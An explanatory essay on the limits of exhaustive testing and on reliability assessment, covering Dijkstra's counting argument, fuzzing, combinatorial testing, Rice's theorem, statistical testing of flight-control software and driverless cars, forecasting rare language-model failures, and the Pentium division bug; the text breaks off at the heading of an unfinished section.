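# The limits of exhaustive testing, and fault tolerance in complex software and hardware

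## What exhaustive testing would require

Exhaustive testing means running a program or circuit on every input it can receive, from every internal state it can be in, and checking every result. This would settle whether the program or circuit works, but it is impossible for almost all software and hardware in use because there are more cases than any computer could run in the age of the universe. Engineers instead test a small sample of the cases, prove mathematically that selected parts are correct, and build in fault tolerance, which is a system's ability to keep giving correct service after some part of it has gone wrong. Aircraft controls, processors and operating systems all depend on some combination of these methods.

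The everyday word "bug" covers three things that the field distinguishes. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is wrong service seen from outside. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, mention a case that involved all three. Aboard the USS Yorktown, an American warship, a program divided by a zero in a database field, which crashed the local network and disabled the entire ship. The fault was the program's missing check for zero, which did no harm until a zero arrived. The error was the invalid division, and the failure was the network crash. An error does not always lead to a failure, for instance when a program overwrites a wrong value before anything uses it.

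The Yorktown failure came from a design fault, which is a mistake in the specification, program or circuit design and is therefore present in every identical copy. A second ship running the same software would also have stopped if given the same zero as input. A physical fault affects one piece of hardware, such as when a particle from space flips a bit in a memory chip or a transistor wears out. A spare copy of the hardware helps with physical faults but not with design faults.

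A test oracle is the means of determining whether a test's output is correct. For an adder, it can be a second, trusted adder. For a video player, testers often settle for a much weaker oracle, such as checking whether the program crashed. An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. Most requests to a cash machine are withdrawals of small round amounts, and hardly any arrive in the second when the clocks change. Tests drawn from that profile can estimate how often customers will encounter a failure, but they are a poor way to check how the system handles a request that comes once in ten years.

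### Counting inputs

A function of one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and an ordinary computer can try them all. According to a comment in the source code of Oil Shell, a command-line program, a single-threaded test of every 32-bit floating-point number takes 12 minutes. In the test code of the Rust programming language, a run through the same numbers is allotted about an hour, and a comment there describes the method as infeasible for any larger type. Going from 32 bits to 64 multiplies the work by 4.3 billion, so a one-hour test would take roughly 490,000 years.

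An adder that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years, and the universe is a little under 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Faster machines barely help, because each extra input bit doubles the number of tests. A machine a thousand times faster could cover only about ten more bits in the same time.

Some useful programs have few enough possible inputs to test exhaustively. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, described an automated test environment that researchers at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used on a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. Ashmore estimated that a 32-core computer could therefore test every input to a program with three 8-bit integers and three one-bit flags,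 or 2^27 combinations, within a day. The oracle, an executable version of the specification, took most of the time; the software alone could run about a million cases a second per core. Ashmore also suggested exhaustively testing only part of the input space. If a monitoring program must shut a plant down under certain conditions, and only a few million inputs meet those conditions, testers can try just those inputs, though they must still consider unnecessary shutdowns.

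The best-known form of the counting argument comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he considered a machine at his university that could multiply two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing all 2^54 of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he repeated the calculation at 2^14 multiplications a second and got 30,000 years. Today, one core doing a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, and a thousand cores in five hours. But word lengths have grown as well, and a 64-bit multiplier has 2^128 input pairs, the same number as the adder.

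Dijkstra argued that the multiplier must get every product right, even though it will only ever perform a tiny fraction of those multiplications, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. A programmer writes "the product of a and b" without knowing the values, and can rely on the result only if the circuit would get every pair right. Testing a sample does not provide that assurance, because it may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra therefore remarked that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The problem is worse in larger programs, because if a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the probability that the whole is correct is something like p^N. If each component has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, that probability is 37 per cent for a thousand components and less than one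 in twenty thousand for ten thousand.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester who tries every input of a function with finitely many inputs has proved it correct. Dijkstra's own wording was narrower. He held that a convincing demonstration of correctness is impossible if the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, seeing only its inputs and outputs. He concluded that the tester must look inside and reason from the structure.

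### State, order, timing and loops

Unlike an adder, most programs store values from one operation to the next, so their results depend on those values as well as on the input. A system's state space is the set of all combinations of values it can store. A turnstile that remembers whether it is locked and counts visitors from 0 to 9,999 has 20,000 states. A program with one kilobyte of memory has up to 2^8192, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. The program will never enter most of these states, but finding out which ones it can enter is a large part of the difficulty of exhaustive testing.

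The order of inputs multiplies the number of tests again, because the correct output can depend on earlier inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the example of a pocket calculator. The correct answer after typing "1+1" is 2, but after typing the same keys again without clearing, it is 13, because the calculator has received "1+11+1". With ten possible commands, there are a trillion sequences of length twelve, and a fault may appear only after a thirteenth command.

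Timing matters wherever two activities share data. If two threads, streams of instructions running side by side, take twenty steps each, the processor can interleave those steps in about 138 billion ways. A test exercises one of them, usually without the tester knowing which. Kuhn and colleagues cite the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events left a low-priority task holding up a more urgent one until critical processes locked. Loops also add to the number of cases. A loop that contains one yes-or-no choice and runs a hundred times has 2^100 possible routes through it, or about 10^30, even though it may be only five lines of code.

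### Why one good test says so little about the next case

A large number of possible cases does not by itself make testing inadequate. A bridge can carry infinitely many different loads, yet engineers approve bridges after a handful of tests. In a 1992 passage that Böhme quotes, John Rushby explained that physical structures behave continuously and software does not. If a bridge sags two centimetres under forty tonnes, it will sag almost as much under thirty-nine, so an engineer can draw a curve through a few measured points and trust the values between them. A program's behaviour can change abruptly at each comparison it makes, so a test gives information only about the sequences of states that the program actually went through.

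The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket is an example of such a jump. Software reused from Ariane 4 had worked at every horizontal velocity that the older rocket reached. Ariane 5 flew faster, and a numerical conversion failed, as Kuhn and colleagues note. The conversion stayed accurate until the number became too large for its storage, so there was no gradual loss of accuracy to warn of the failure.

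### Coverage and fuzzing

Testers who cannot try everything need some measure of how much they have tried. The usual one is code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that at least one test has executed. Low coverage shows that much of the program is untested, but even high coverage is limited evidence that the program works, because a fault usually appears only when a statement runs with particular values. For example, a single test with y = 8 executes every statement in a function that returns 100 / (y − 7), but the function still fails at y = 7.

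Fuzzing increases the number of values tested. A fuzzer generates inputs automatically, often millions of them, and checks for crashes. It needs no detailed specification, only a crude oracle such as AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it touches memory outside its bounds. A fuzzer detects only the failures its oracle detects, so with such an oracle, a program that returns a wrong answer without crashing passes.

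FFmpeg, the library that decodes video for much of the internet, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the flaw in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices. While decoding, FFmpeg often has to check whether the neighbouring block of pixels belongs to the same slice, so it keeps a table with the slice number of every block. Entries in the table are 16-bit numbers, but the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. FFmpeg first fills the table with the value 65,535 to mark positions that don't yet belong to any slice. This causes no problems with real video, which has a handful of slices per frame. But if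 someone constructs a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535. When FFmpeg decodes a block in that slice beside an empty position, the two numbers match, so it treats a neighbour that does not exist as real. The program then writes outside its memory and crashes.

The faulty use of that value dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it exploitable. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the line in question five million times without catching the problem. Code coverage would count the line as fully tested, but none of those runs included the one number that exposes the flaw. The five million figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of its own product, but there is outside evidence for the flaw itself, since PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the FFmpeg project thanked Anthropic for working patches. Carlini and colleagues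 rate the flaw below critical severity and think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The model read the source code, formed hypotheses about where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check them. This is close to Dijkstra's advice to stop treating the mechanism as a black box, but it was still a search and could not guarantee finding every flaw either. Similar flaws have turned up in other long-tested projects. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026, with 629 known to have patches.

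A program may still contain errors after a fuzzer finds none, so testers need a way to estimate the remaining risk. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the individual researcher decided from experience when to stop. Böhme proposes using a method from ecology, which estimates how many species remain unseen from the number seen only once. Each branch of the program counts as a species. If f₁ branches have been reached by exactly one of n test inputs, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about f₁/n. With ten million inputs and twenty branches seen once, that chance is two in a million. If no error has appeared so far, the same figure is an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one.

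This answers Rushby, since the estimate does not assume continuity. But it holds only for inputs that the same fuzzer generates in the same way. For FFmpeg, the estimate could have been perfectly accurate for random videos, which would almost never contain 65,536 slices in a frame, but an attacker does not choose videos at random.

### Testing all small combinations

Combinatorial testing is based on the observation that most faults need only a few conditions to occur together. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives an example from his study of medical device recalls. A device failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres a minute. Any test with those two settings would have found the fault, whatever the other settings were. If every fault in a program depends on at most t parameters, tests that cover every combination of values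 for every set of t parameters will trigger all the faults.

Covering every combination of values for a few inputs at a time takes far fewer tests than covering every possible setting, because each test covers many such combinations. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each, which has 10^20 possible settings. There are 190 ways to choose two of the inputs and 100 pairs of values for each choice, so 19,000 pairs need a test. Each test covers 190 pairs, so at least 100 tests are needed, and one existing tool covers all the pairs in 180. Covering all combinations of four inputs takes more, perhaps 20,000 tests, which a machine can still generate and run.

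Whether this is good enough depends on how many conditions real faults need. Kuhn and colleagues collected what evidence there was:

| Software | What the fault records showed |
|---|---|
| Medical devices recalled over 15 years (109 recalls with enough detail, out of 342) | Testing all pairs would have found 97 per cent; the most complex fault needed four conditions |
| Mozilla browser and Apache web server | One or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of failures; none needed more than six |
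| Planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe | Testing all pairs found over 80 per cent of two classes of planner fault, but only about half of the engine and interface faults |

They added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, and across all the software they reviewed, no failure required more than six conditions to trigger it. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, now describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive" on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, but adds that they do not guarantee finding every defect.

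Fault records may overstate the pattern, because they contain only faults that somebody noticed and managed to describe, and a fault that needs nine conditions is less likely to be among them. Two thirds of the 342 medical recalls lacked enough detail to be counted. The method also did much worse in a later experiment. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) tried it on industrial embedded software with deliberately inserted faults. Tests of all pairs found 52 per cent of the faults on average, and tests of all four-way combinations found only 60 per cent. Inserted faults may differ from natural ones, and the paper calls the result inconclusive, but it suggests that the missing factor may have been timing, which a table of settings leaves out. Kuhn and colleagues had already cautioned in 2004 that the method suits software whose behaviour does not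 depend on complicated sequences of events.

Their other condition is that each parameter has few values. Most have many, so testers divide the range into classes and try one value from each, assuming that the others in the class behave alike. That assumption relies on some of the continuity that software lacks. The FFmpeg flaw depended on essentially one parameter, the number of slices in a frame. Testing all pairs, or all sextuples, would have found it only if someone had thought to make "65,536 or more" a separate class.

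### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that rules out one alternative to sampling, a program that could read any other program and determine whether it is correct. The theorem applies to any set S that contains at least one computable function but not all of them. These functions may be undefined on some inputs because the program never stops there. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine, in finite time, whether the function that program computes belongs to S. For example, S could contain only the function that returns 0 for every input, or all computable functions that never return a negative number. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

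The proof shows that any such algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program M ever stops on a given input x. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in general. We can assume that the function that is undefined everywhere is outside S, because otherwise we can swap S and its complement. Let G be a program whose function is in S. We can then write a new program that runs M on x, discards the result, and does whatever G does. If M stops, the new program computes the same function as G, which is in S. If M runs forever, the new program never gives an answer, so its function is undefined everywhere and is outside S. An algorithm that could tell whether a program's function is in S could therefore also tell whether M stops on x.

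The theorem shows that no single procedure can give the right verdict on every program. It does not rule out a procedure that sometimes returns "don't know", or a proof that a particular program is correct, especially one written with the proof in mind. Strictly, the theorem also applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but the obstacle is again the number of states.

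Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a design meets a written specification for all inputs the proof covers. Dijkstra's notes give a small example of the reasoning, done by hand. A program holds two numbers, r and d, with r at least 0 and less than d. It halves d and then, if d is now no greater than r, subtracts d from r. The proof must show that r is still at least 0 and less than d afterwards. After the halving, r is less than twice the new d. If r is also less than the new d, the program leaves r unchanged and the claim holds. Otherwise, r is at least d and less than 2d, so subtracting d leaves r at least 0 and less than d. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many pairs of numbers that meet the starting condition, without any tests.

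The argument assumes that halving is exact. It can fail on a machine that drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. If d = 3 and r = 2, for example, halving makes d equal to 1, the subtraction makes r equal to 1, and r is no longer less than d.

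## Flight-control software and the arithmetic of statistical testing

When engineers cannot try every input or prove a whole program correct, they can still estimate how often it fails by testing it on a random sample of inputs. For most software, one failure in ten thousand uses would be a good result. Flight-control software, which turns the pilot's commands and sensor readings into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces, must meet a much stricter target because one failure can kill everyone on board. At its strictest, the usual requirement is a failure probability of 10^-9, or one in a billion, for a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that it would take about a million years of testing to show that a program meets this requirement.

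### From one input to a whole flight

A flight-control program reads its inputs and computes a response ten or more times a second. Let p be the probability that it fails on any one input, K the number of inputs per hour and t the length of the flight in hours. The program handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p, and all Kt inputs with probability (1 − p)^(Kt). The probability of at least one failure during the flight is therefore

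1 − (1 − p)^(Kt),

which is very close to Ktp when p is tiny. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, so p has to be below 10^-9 / 360,000, or about 2.8 × 10^-15.

The program behaves the same way each time it receives the same input in the same state. The randomness in the model comes from the flight, because nobody knows when the weather, the pilot and the sensors will produce an input that triggers a fault. The model also assumes that p stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if p varied during the flight, testers would need even more data, since they would have to estimate p separately for each stage.

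The traditional way to measure reliability is a life test, in which engineers run copies of a system under realistic conditions and record when they fail. A system that just meets the target fails on average once in 10^10 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
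| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are the shortest possible tests, and they would give poor estimates because a single failure can easily come early or late by chance. The systems are also expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

### Learning from bugs already fixed

A life test of the finished program ignores the failures recorded during debugging. Reliability growth models fit a curve to those failures, tracking how they changed as programmers removed bugs, and use the curve to estimate how reliable the latest version is.

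Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. Over six recorded stages of debugging, the failure probability of the program called A1 fell from 0.98 per input to 0.00077. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these numbers, which amounts to assuming that each repair cuts the failure rate by about three quarters. On that assumption, the failure probability reaches 2.8 × 10^-15 once programmers have removed 23 bugs. But they can't remove the 23rd bug until a test exposes it, which, according to the fitted line, would happen about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

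Even this overstates A1's improvement, because its failure rate fell by only about a third per repair between the third recorded stage and the sixth. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* why progress tends to slow down. Testing usually exposes the most frequent faults first, so later ones are harder to find and removing them reduces the failure rate less. He cites data on nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these barely changes the failure rate, although a large number of them together can affect it.

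Littlewood has another objection, which applies even when the target is modest. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the program's history before the repair gives no information about how bad that fault might be. He therefore recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the tests it has passed since the last change. The count would also restart whenever a self-modifying system rewrote its own code.

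### Slow systems and faster computers

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that handle few inputs per flight. Such a system can have a larger p, and since testers need 1/p inputs on average to see a failure, it needs fewer tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to reach the target, one that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days. They do not think this would help much with real-time control, because aircraft cannot sample less often to make testing easier, slower systems tend to do more computing per input, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

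Computers have become much faster since 1993, which weakens part of this argument. For a small program with a fast oracle, computing time alone no longer rules out the test. A flight-control program requires about 3.6 × 10^14 test inputs. Ashmore's test environment ran 320 cases a second per core, including the check against an oracle, so 10,000 such cores could run them all in under four years.

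Choosing realistic inputs is a bigger obstacle. A simulated test gives the right failure rate only if rare situations occur in it as often as in real flights. If the simulator's designers leave out a combination of sensor faults and weather that occurs once in ten million flights, and the program fails in that situation, it fails a hundred times as often as its target allows. The simulator could run for a billion flights without revealing this. To make the simulator accurate enough, its designers would already have to know about the rare events that the test is meant to discover.

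### What a perfect record can show

A program that fails with probability p on each test has probability (1 − p)^n of passing n independent tests in a row. To give any program whose failure probability is above some limit at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, testers need (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05 when p is at the limit. Taking logarithms gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n tests produce no failures, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

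The 95 per cent describes how well the test screens out bad programs, not the probability that this particular program is good. That probability also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the program was good. With a limit of 10^-9 per ten-hour flight, the bound requires three billion flights without a failure.

People often apply the rule where it does not hold, because it is so simple. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe clients who collect the operating hours of an existing product, put them into the formula and announce the result. The formula assumes that each run is independent of the others, that somebody notices every failure, and that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions must be identical, not just similar. Some critical software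 has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs turns on, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. If the old users never entered that combination and a new user sometimes does, years of perfect operation do not show how reliable the software will be for the new user. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

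In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only about even odds of running for another t₀ without failing. A simple version of the argument assumes that the failure rate λ is constant but unknown, and that every value of λ is equally plausible before the test. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so a run without failures makes high rates less plausible. Weighting each rate by this probability and averaging gives a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that the system survives another t hours, which is one half when t = t₀. For the probability of failure over the next ten hours to be as low as 10^-9, t₀ must be about 10^10 hours, the same figure as in the life test.

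This result depends on the system and its conditions staying the same, and on the testers starting with no opinion about the failure rate. Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and that knowledge can improve the odds.

### Driverless cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* concluded that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The best-known figure is 275 million miles, which RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives as the distance needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous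 Vehicles*, and three divided by that rate is 275 million. The cars would have to cover that distance without a death. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, has now almost covered the distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the bound would support only a claim that the rate is below 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human average that Kalra and Paddock used.

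Less severe crashes are more informative because they are more common. The most serious category in Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which someone was badly hurt or killed. Human drivers have about 0.21 of these per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates. At that rate, they would have had about 58 over the distance Waymo's cars drove, while Waymo's figures imply that its cars had three. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, so the fleet's record is strong evidence about serious crashes in general, but weaker evidence about deaths alone.

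The remaining doubts are mostly about whether the comparison is fair. Waymo does its own calculations, although it uses peer-reviewed methods and crash reports it must file with a federal regulator. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also approves new software releases over time, so the miles come from a series of programs. Under Littlewood's rule about repairs, only the miles driven since the last change would count. That seems too strict when a new version shares most of its code and behaviour with the old one, but counting the older miles requires an argument that the changes did no harm.

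Waymo collected these miles while carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before putting cars on sale. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message in which Strigini defended their calculation as correct if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually have other evidence, such as design reviews, partial proofs and the record of similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few engineers could honestly give one in such detail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews conservative Bayesian inference, which other researchers introduced in 2011 to deal with this problem.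 The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result.

For example, suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any testing, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 demands, with 99 per cent confidence. In the worst case, there is a 90 per cent probability that the failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 and a 10 per cent probability that it is just above one in 10,000, the rate at which a system that misses the requirement is most likely to pass the tests. The odds that the system meets the requirement start at 9 to 1 and become 9e^(0.00009n) to 1 after n tests without a failure. They reach 99 to 1 after about 26,600 tests, compared with 46,000 under the zero-failure bound.

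This saving is useful, but flight-control software would still need an impractical number of test flights. If the assessor has 90 per cent confidence in a rate ten times better than 10^-9 per flight, the same formula still requires about 2.7 billion flights. Prior evidence changes the number of tests by only a moderate factor unless the assessor was already almost certain. In that case, the certainty comes from the earlier evidence, and any error in that evidence carries over into the assessor's conclusion.

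The method can also account for doubts about the tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allowed for the possibility that the result of one test affects the next. In the extreme case, a program that passes the first test passes all of them. A program with failure probability x then passes every test with probability 1 − x, however many tests it takes, so even a program well outside the requirement will almost certainly pass. Something like this can happen if all the tests are too easy or if the oracle misses failures.

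Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor has even a 5 per cent suspicion of this kind, confidence in the system first rises with each successful test and then falls towards zero, because a long enough perfect record is easier to explain by bad tests than by a program with a small failure rate. The effect is strongest if the assessor rules out a fault-free program, which would also explain a perfect record. If the assessor allows for that possibility, Salako and Zhao's preliminary results agree much better with the ordinary calculation. Either way, the sensible response to a suspiciously perfect record is to check the tests and the oracle before running more tests.

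### Sizewell B and lower targets

Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Engineers could lower the reliability requirement to a level that testing can verify, or they could stop trying to show by experiment that the software meets it.

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, is an example of the first. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and acts when the reactor needs to shut down. This happens rarely, so the system resembles the slow ones in Butler and Finelli's exception, and testers can simulate many years of demands in a short time. According to Littlewood, the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The experts who assessed the software decided that their evidence supported only one in 1,000, but they re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that this was enough. (Salako and Zhao say instead that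 the stricter target belonged to the backup system.) For 99 per cent confidence in the stricter figure, the bound requires about 46,000 demands without a failure, and researchers ran a test on that scale after the plant received its licence.

The backup makes a stronger claim about reliability possible. It is hard-wired and so much simpler than the primary that engineers might hope to prove it correct. Littlewood suggests asking how likely it is to be perfect, instead of how often it fails. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup has some fault and, pessimistically, that a faulty backup always fails when the primary does. If the primary fails once in 10,000 demands, the chance of both failing on a given demand is at most one in a million. Testing could never establish that figure at reasonable cost, but engineers could feasibly support each of the two separate claims.

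The multiplication is valid only if a fault in the backup and a failure of the primary are statistically independent. Littlewood considers this assumption more plausible than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently, which Butler and Finelli also rejected for separately written versions of the same program. The 1 per cent figure is still largely a judgement about how far to trust a proof and its specification.

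In its 1992 guidelines for civil aviation software, the industry body RTCA concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of remaining software errors with enough confidence. It therefore set no numerical failure rate for software and instead recommended development and checking practices. Littlewood objects that good practice is necessary but that nobody has shown it to be sufficient for a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. He also acknowledges that the safety records of recent civil aircraft supported the claims made before they entered service. A program can be far more reliable than anyone could have demonstrated beforehand, and Butler and Finelli's calculation is not evidence against this.

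### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Developers of large language models have a similar problem with scale. They might test a model on a few thousand questions before releasing it to users who send billions a day. A harmful answer given once in a million questions will probably not appear in the test, but it will appear many times after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such behaviour from a test too small to show it.

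Jones and colleagues' method relies on the variation in a language model's answers to the same question. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful, but they estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each question. If the model refuses a question 999 times in 1,000, an ordinary test would usually record a pass. The one-in-1,000 probability of a harmful answer shows that the model came closer to failing on that question than on one it refuses every time.

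They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. In their model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions has a probability of 10^-6 and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10^-4. The negative logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. At 10,000 questions it would fall to about 2.7, which is a probability of 0.2 per cent, and at 100,000 the forecast probability is nearly 2 per cent. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

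Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's own models, using automatically written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been large. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the most dangerous ones.

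These results are good enough to warn a developer about a problem before release, but a forecast of low risk is weaker evidence because the method often underestimates risk. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of questions as the testers, and the experiments did not include attackers who change their approach after a refusal. It does not carry over directly to flight-control software. A deterministic program always gives the same answer to the same input in the same state, so repeating a test that it passed does not show how close it came to failing.

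Butler and Finelli warned against such extrapolation. They argued that a model that fits well at measurable failure rates may be wrong at much lower rates, and that experiments cannot settle whether it is. Jones and colleagues partly meet this objection, because they tested their forecasts by running the larger number of questions. Their checks support extending the trend by two or three orders of magnitude within the range they tested. A forecast from 90,000 questions to a billion would have to extend it by another four orders of magnitude.

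## The Pentium division bug and the move to proof in chip design

Chip designers ran into the limits of testing with division, a far simpler function than flight control. In 1994, customers learned that Intel's new Pentium processor got about one in 9 billion random divisions wrong. The fault was in the design, so every chip of that version had it, and replacing them cost Intel $475 million. Because division has an exact specification, a proof can cover all the cases that tests leave out. Intel and its competitor AMD both turned to such proofs for their arithmetic circuits.

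### How Nicely found the fault

The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) recounts the search. He calculated each sum twice, once with the processor's floating-point unit, which handles fractions, and once to many more digits with integer arithmetic. In June 1994 one of his results, a count of primes, disagreed with the published value. He spent months checking his 3,000 lines of code and found an error in his compiler, which he blamed for a time.

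In October a Pentium and an older Intel 486 gave different sums, and he traced the difference to a single division, 1/824,633,702,441. The same wrong answer appeared in another programming language and in a spreadsheet, and also on a colleague's Pentium and one on display in an office-supply shop. Few users would have noticed the error, because few do every calculation twice, which would give them a test oracle for their own work.

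Intel had already found the fault in its own tests in May 1994 and quietly corrected the design for later chips, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024). After Nicely's emails reached the press, Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. It dropped this requirement on 19 December, a week after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers.

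By then Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed floating-point units himself, had found the worst known case:

| | 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449… |
| Faulty Pentium | 1.333739068… |

When a faulty Pentium divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the quotient is wrong from the fifth significant digit onwards. Multiplying the quotient by 3,145,727 and subtracting the result from 4,195,835 should give 0, but a faulty Pentium gives 256.

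### SRT division

The hard part of long division on paper is guessing how many times the divisor goes into what is left. The 486 did long division in binary and produced one bit of the quotient per clock cycle. The Pentium used a faster method called SRT division, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, which works in base 4 and produces two bits per step. Each quotient digit is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so if one digit is too high, a negative digit can correct it at the next step.

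Let d be the divisor, scaled to lie between 1 and 2, and let p be the partial remainder, the part of the dividend still to be divided. At each step, the chip looks up a digit q in a table, subtracts q times d from p, and multiplies what is left by 4:

p_new = 4(p − qd).

Suppose d = 1 and p = 1.5. If the chip picks the digit 1, it has 0.5 left, which is multiplied by 4 to give 2. The next digit is then 2, and the quotient is 1 + 2/4 = 1.5. If it picks 2 instead, it has −0.5 left, which becomes −2. The next digit is then −2, and the quotient is 2 − 2/4, which is also 1.5. Since two digits are often acceptable, the chip can choose one from rough values of p and d. It uses seven bits of p and four of d, and these 11 bits select one of the 2,048 cells in the table.

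The chosen digit must still be within 2/3 of p/d, because all the later digits together can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, which is 2/3. The largest digit is 2, so p/d must never exceed 8/3. If the chip picks an acceptable digit, it has at most 2d/3 left, and multiplying by 4 gives at most 8d/3 again. The condition that p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3 is therefore an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and remains true after every step. As long as it holds, each new digit cuts the largest possible error in the quotient to a quarter of its previous size.

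### The missing table entries

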